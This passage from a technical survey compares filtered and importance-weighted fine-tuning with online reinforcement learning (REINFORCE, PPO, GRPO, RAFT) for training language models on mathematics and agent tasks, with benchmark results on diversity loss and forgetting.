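On randomly generated mazes, MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze did better than a REINFORCE variant with 128. When used to train models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single attempts and was 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient at repeated sampling with a perfect check. On a small fixed set of problems, it learned more slowly at first and overtook the other methods only after about 30 passes through the data.

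Davis and Recht see no reason in principle to prefer the logarithm. If a model is flexible enough, every increasing function leads to the same optimum, at which all answers are correct. They add that average log success is not a true maximum-likelihood objective when a question has several correct answers. The MaxRL results don't contradict their argument, because they concern models that share parameters across prompts and stop short of the optimum. The results are evidence that extra weight on hard prompts helps in those experiments, but they don't show that the logarithm is always the right choice.

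### Importance-weighted fine-tuning

Filtered fine-tuning maximizes a lower bound on the expected reward, and the bound becomes loose as the model moves away from the one that wrote the data. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, propose weights that tighten it. The argument uses the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, which is an equality only at u = 1. Let μ be the model that wrote the data, π the model in training and R the reward, which is 0 or 1. Setting u = π/μ gives

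J(π) = E[R π/μ] ≥ J(μ) + E[R log(π/μ)], averaging over answers from μ.

Only the log π term on the right depends on the model being trained, so maximizing this bound is ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers. For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1, an exact refit makes every correct answer ten times as likely. This raises the true success rate to 1, but it raises the bound only to 0.1 + 0.1 × log 10 = 0.33.

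To tighten the bound, take a recent copy q of the model and give each correct answer the weight q/μ:

J(π) ≥ E[(q/μ) R (1 + log(π/q))].

This bound is exact when π equals q. In the example, setting q to the refitted model raises the bound from 0.33 to 1. The weights are the importance weights that Hachiya and colleagues used to reuse old runs, so they carry the same risk of high variance. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested an implementation that applies the weights to single tokens and limits them to between 0.2 and 1.8.

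Qin and Springenberg report 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and results competitive with more advanced reinforcement learning. Other researchers had mixed results. In *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), a model with 3 billion parameters scored 5.13% on a mathematics test with importance weighting and 8.65% with plain fine-tuning. The paper also notes that importance weighting requires extra computation for a reference model. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that training with importance weighting was stable but that its own method performed better in the end. A tighter bound evidently does not ensure a better model once weights are clipped and data are limited.

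*On the Generalization of SFT* weights each token by its current probability instead. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) prove in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that this also tightens the bound, but they show that the model then concentrates on examples to which it already assigns high probability. After training on 10,000 medical questions, the fine-tuned model scored 2.19 points below the base model. With an added KL penalty for departing from the base model, it scored 10.65 points above it.

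### Learning from failed samples

Filtering discards incorrect answers before the model is fitted. A prompt with no correct answers therefore contributes nothing to training, and the computation used to generate its answers is wasted. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) add that training without failures keeps the model closer to the one that generated the data, which limits how much it can improve before it needs new samples.

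The simplest way to include failures is to give them a weight of −1, so that the fit lowers their probability. On a fixed dataset this can ruin the model. Lowering a failed answer's probability from 1% to 0.1% improves the objective by 2.3, and lowering it to 0.01% improves it by another 2.3. The gain has no limit, so training keeps pushing down answers that the model has already stopped giving. Fresh samples avoid this problem because they rarely include answers with tiny probabilities.

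Le Roux and colleagues multiply the weight of each failure by π/μ, capped at 1. When the probability of a failed answer has fallen to a tenth of its original value, its weight is a tenth as large, so training lowers that probability less strongly. Correct answers keep their full weight, as in ordinary filtering. This method is outside the EM framework because it gives failures negative weights, and EM requires non-negative ones.

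In tests on GSM8K with an 8-billion-parameter model, uncorrected REINFORCE deteriorated and PPO stopped improving as the model moved away from the one that generated the data, while the tapered method continued to improve. After several rounds of training on selected data, 8-billion-parameter models matched a 70-billion-parameter model.

For agents that take many steps, a failed run can still contain useful actions. Slinko and colleagues used a stronger model to label each step of failed programming runs and did not train on the harmful ones. The harmful steps stay in the context, so the trained model still learns how to recover from mistakes. The runs came from a teacher model, so the experiment tests the filter but not the self-training loop.

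After training on all runs without a filter, the model resolved 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Training only on successful runs raised this to 30.9%. Adding the failed runs with their harmful steps masked raised it to 32.2%, a further gain of 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3).

The stronger model's labels were inaccurate, identifying only 28% of the harmful steps in runs that people had also labeled. Masking steps in the successful runs as well lowered the result to 29.4%, perhaps because it removed useful actions. The chance of at least one success in seven attempts was 45.8% with either filter, so step-level masking improved reliability without widening the range of tasks the model could solve.

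### Comparison with online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning draws new samples after every small update and usually learns from incorrect samples too. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) confirms for language models that the first gradient step on the correct samples follows the policy gradient. As before, later steps on the same samples do not follow it.

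In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches under similar conditions, with four samples per prompt. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT with clipped importance weights | 56.1% | 27.6% |
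| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT trains only on correct answers, yet with clipped importance weights it came within a point of GRPO on both models. Without clipping, the importance weights made RAFT's results worse. Training on wrong answers does not always help, even with fresh samples. Xiong and colleagues also found that much of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE came from ignoring prompts on which every answer was wrong. On those prompts all rewards are equal, so GRPO's weights are zero, whereas REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1 lowers the probability of every answer.

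*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) offers a reason why online training can still do better. It studies training on human preferences, where judging an answer is often easier than writing one. A model can learn the simpler judging rule from relatively little data, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for such rules. Filtering the model's own samples with the same judging rule could share some of this benefit, since it also selects among generated answers by judging them.

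In theory, filtering preserves diversity among correct answers better than a policy-gradient step does, because an exact refit keeps their relative proportions. If the only two correct answers have probabilities of 6% and 4%, the refit raises them to 60% and 40%, which keeps their ratio at 1.5. A policy-gradient step changes the ratio when each answer has its own adjustable score. The more likely answer is sampled more often, so its score rises more, and a step with a learning rate of 10 raises the ratio to about 1.8. Fitting the model to the filtered samples also raises the ratio at first, and the ratio returns to 1.5 only if training continues to the optimum.

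In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, RAFT improved faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 updates, but its answers quickly became less varied and GRPO overtook it. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the most severe loss of variety when training uses only tokens with non-negative advantages. Small samples contribute to this loss. If two correct solutions are equally likely and the model is fitted to four correct samples, there is a 12.5% chance that all four contain the same solution. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) finds that both RAFT and policy-gradient updates favor reasoning paths that are already easy for the model, and proposes discarding answers to which the model assigns too high a probability.

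Online methods can lose variety too. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* found that GRPO improved single attempts but lowered pass@k for large k, so the trained model solved fewer problems than the original when both had many attempts. By contrast, ReST-EM raised pass@k at every k that Singh and colleagues tested. It also raised accuracy on MATH from 44.0% to 48.8% under majority voting over 64 answers. Three rounds with 32 samples per problem may have been too few to cause the decline that appeared over hundreds of RAFT updates.

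Forgetting is the loss of skills outside the training task. Among all policies that always answer a given prompt correctly, the exact refit has the smallest KL divergence from the old policy, which is log(1/p) for a pass rate of p, or 2.3 when p is 0.1. On the training prompts, the refit therefore changes the policy no more than is needed to always answer correctly, though shared parameters can still alter other behavior. Singh and colleagues found no major decline on a broad set of reasoning tasks after ReST-EM training on MATH or APPS. In *RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less* (2025), which *PriFT* (2026) cites, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue that online methods forget less. The ReST-EM results do not test that claim because they include no online method.

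Li and Shi (2026), in *Never Stop Thinking*, describe a loss of skill during filtering. They trained voice agents on selected runs and preferred brief ones throughout. The agents became worse at tasks that require several tool calls in a row, for which brief runs are unsuitable. Online reinforcement learning with a reward adapted to each type of task later raised the completion rate on streaming tasks from 48% to 73%. This stage changed both the reward and the training method, so the improvement cannot be credited to online sampling alone.
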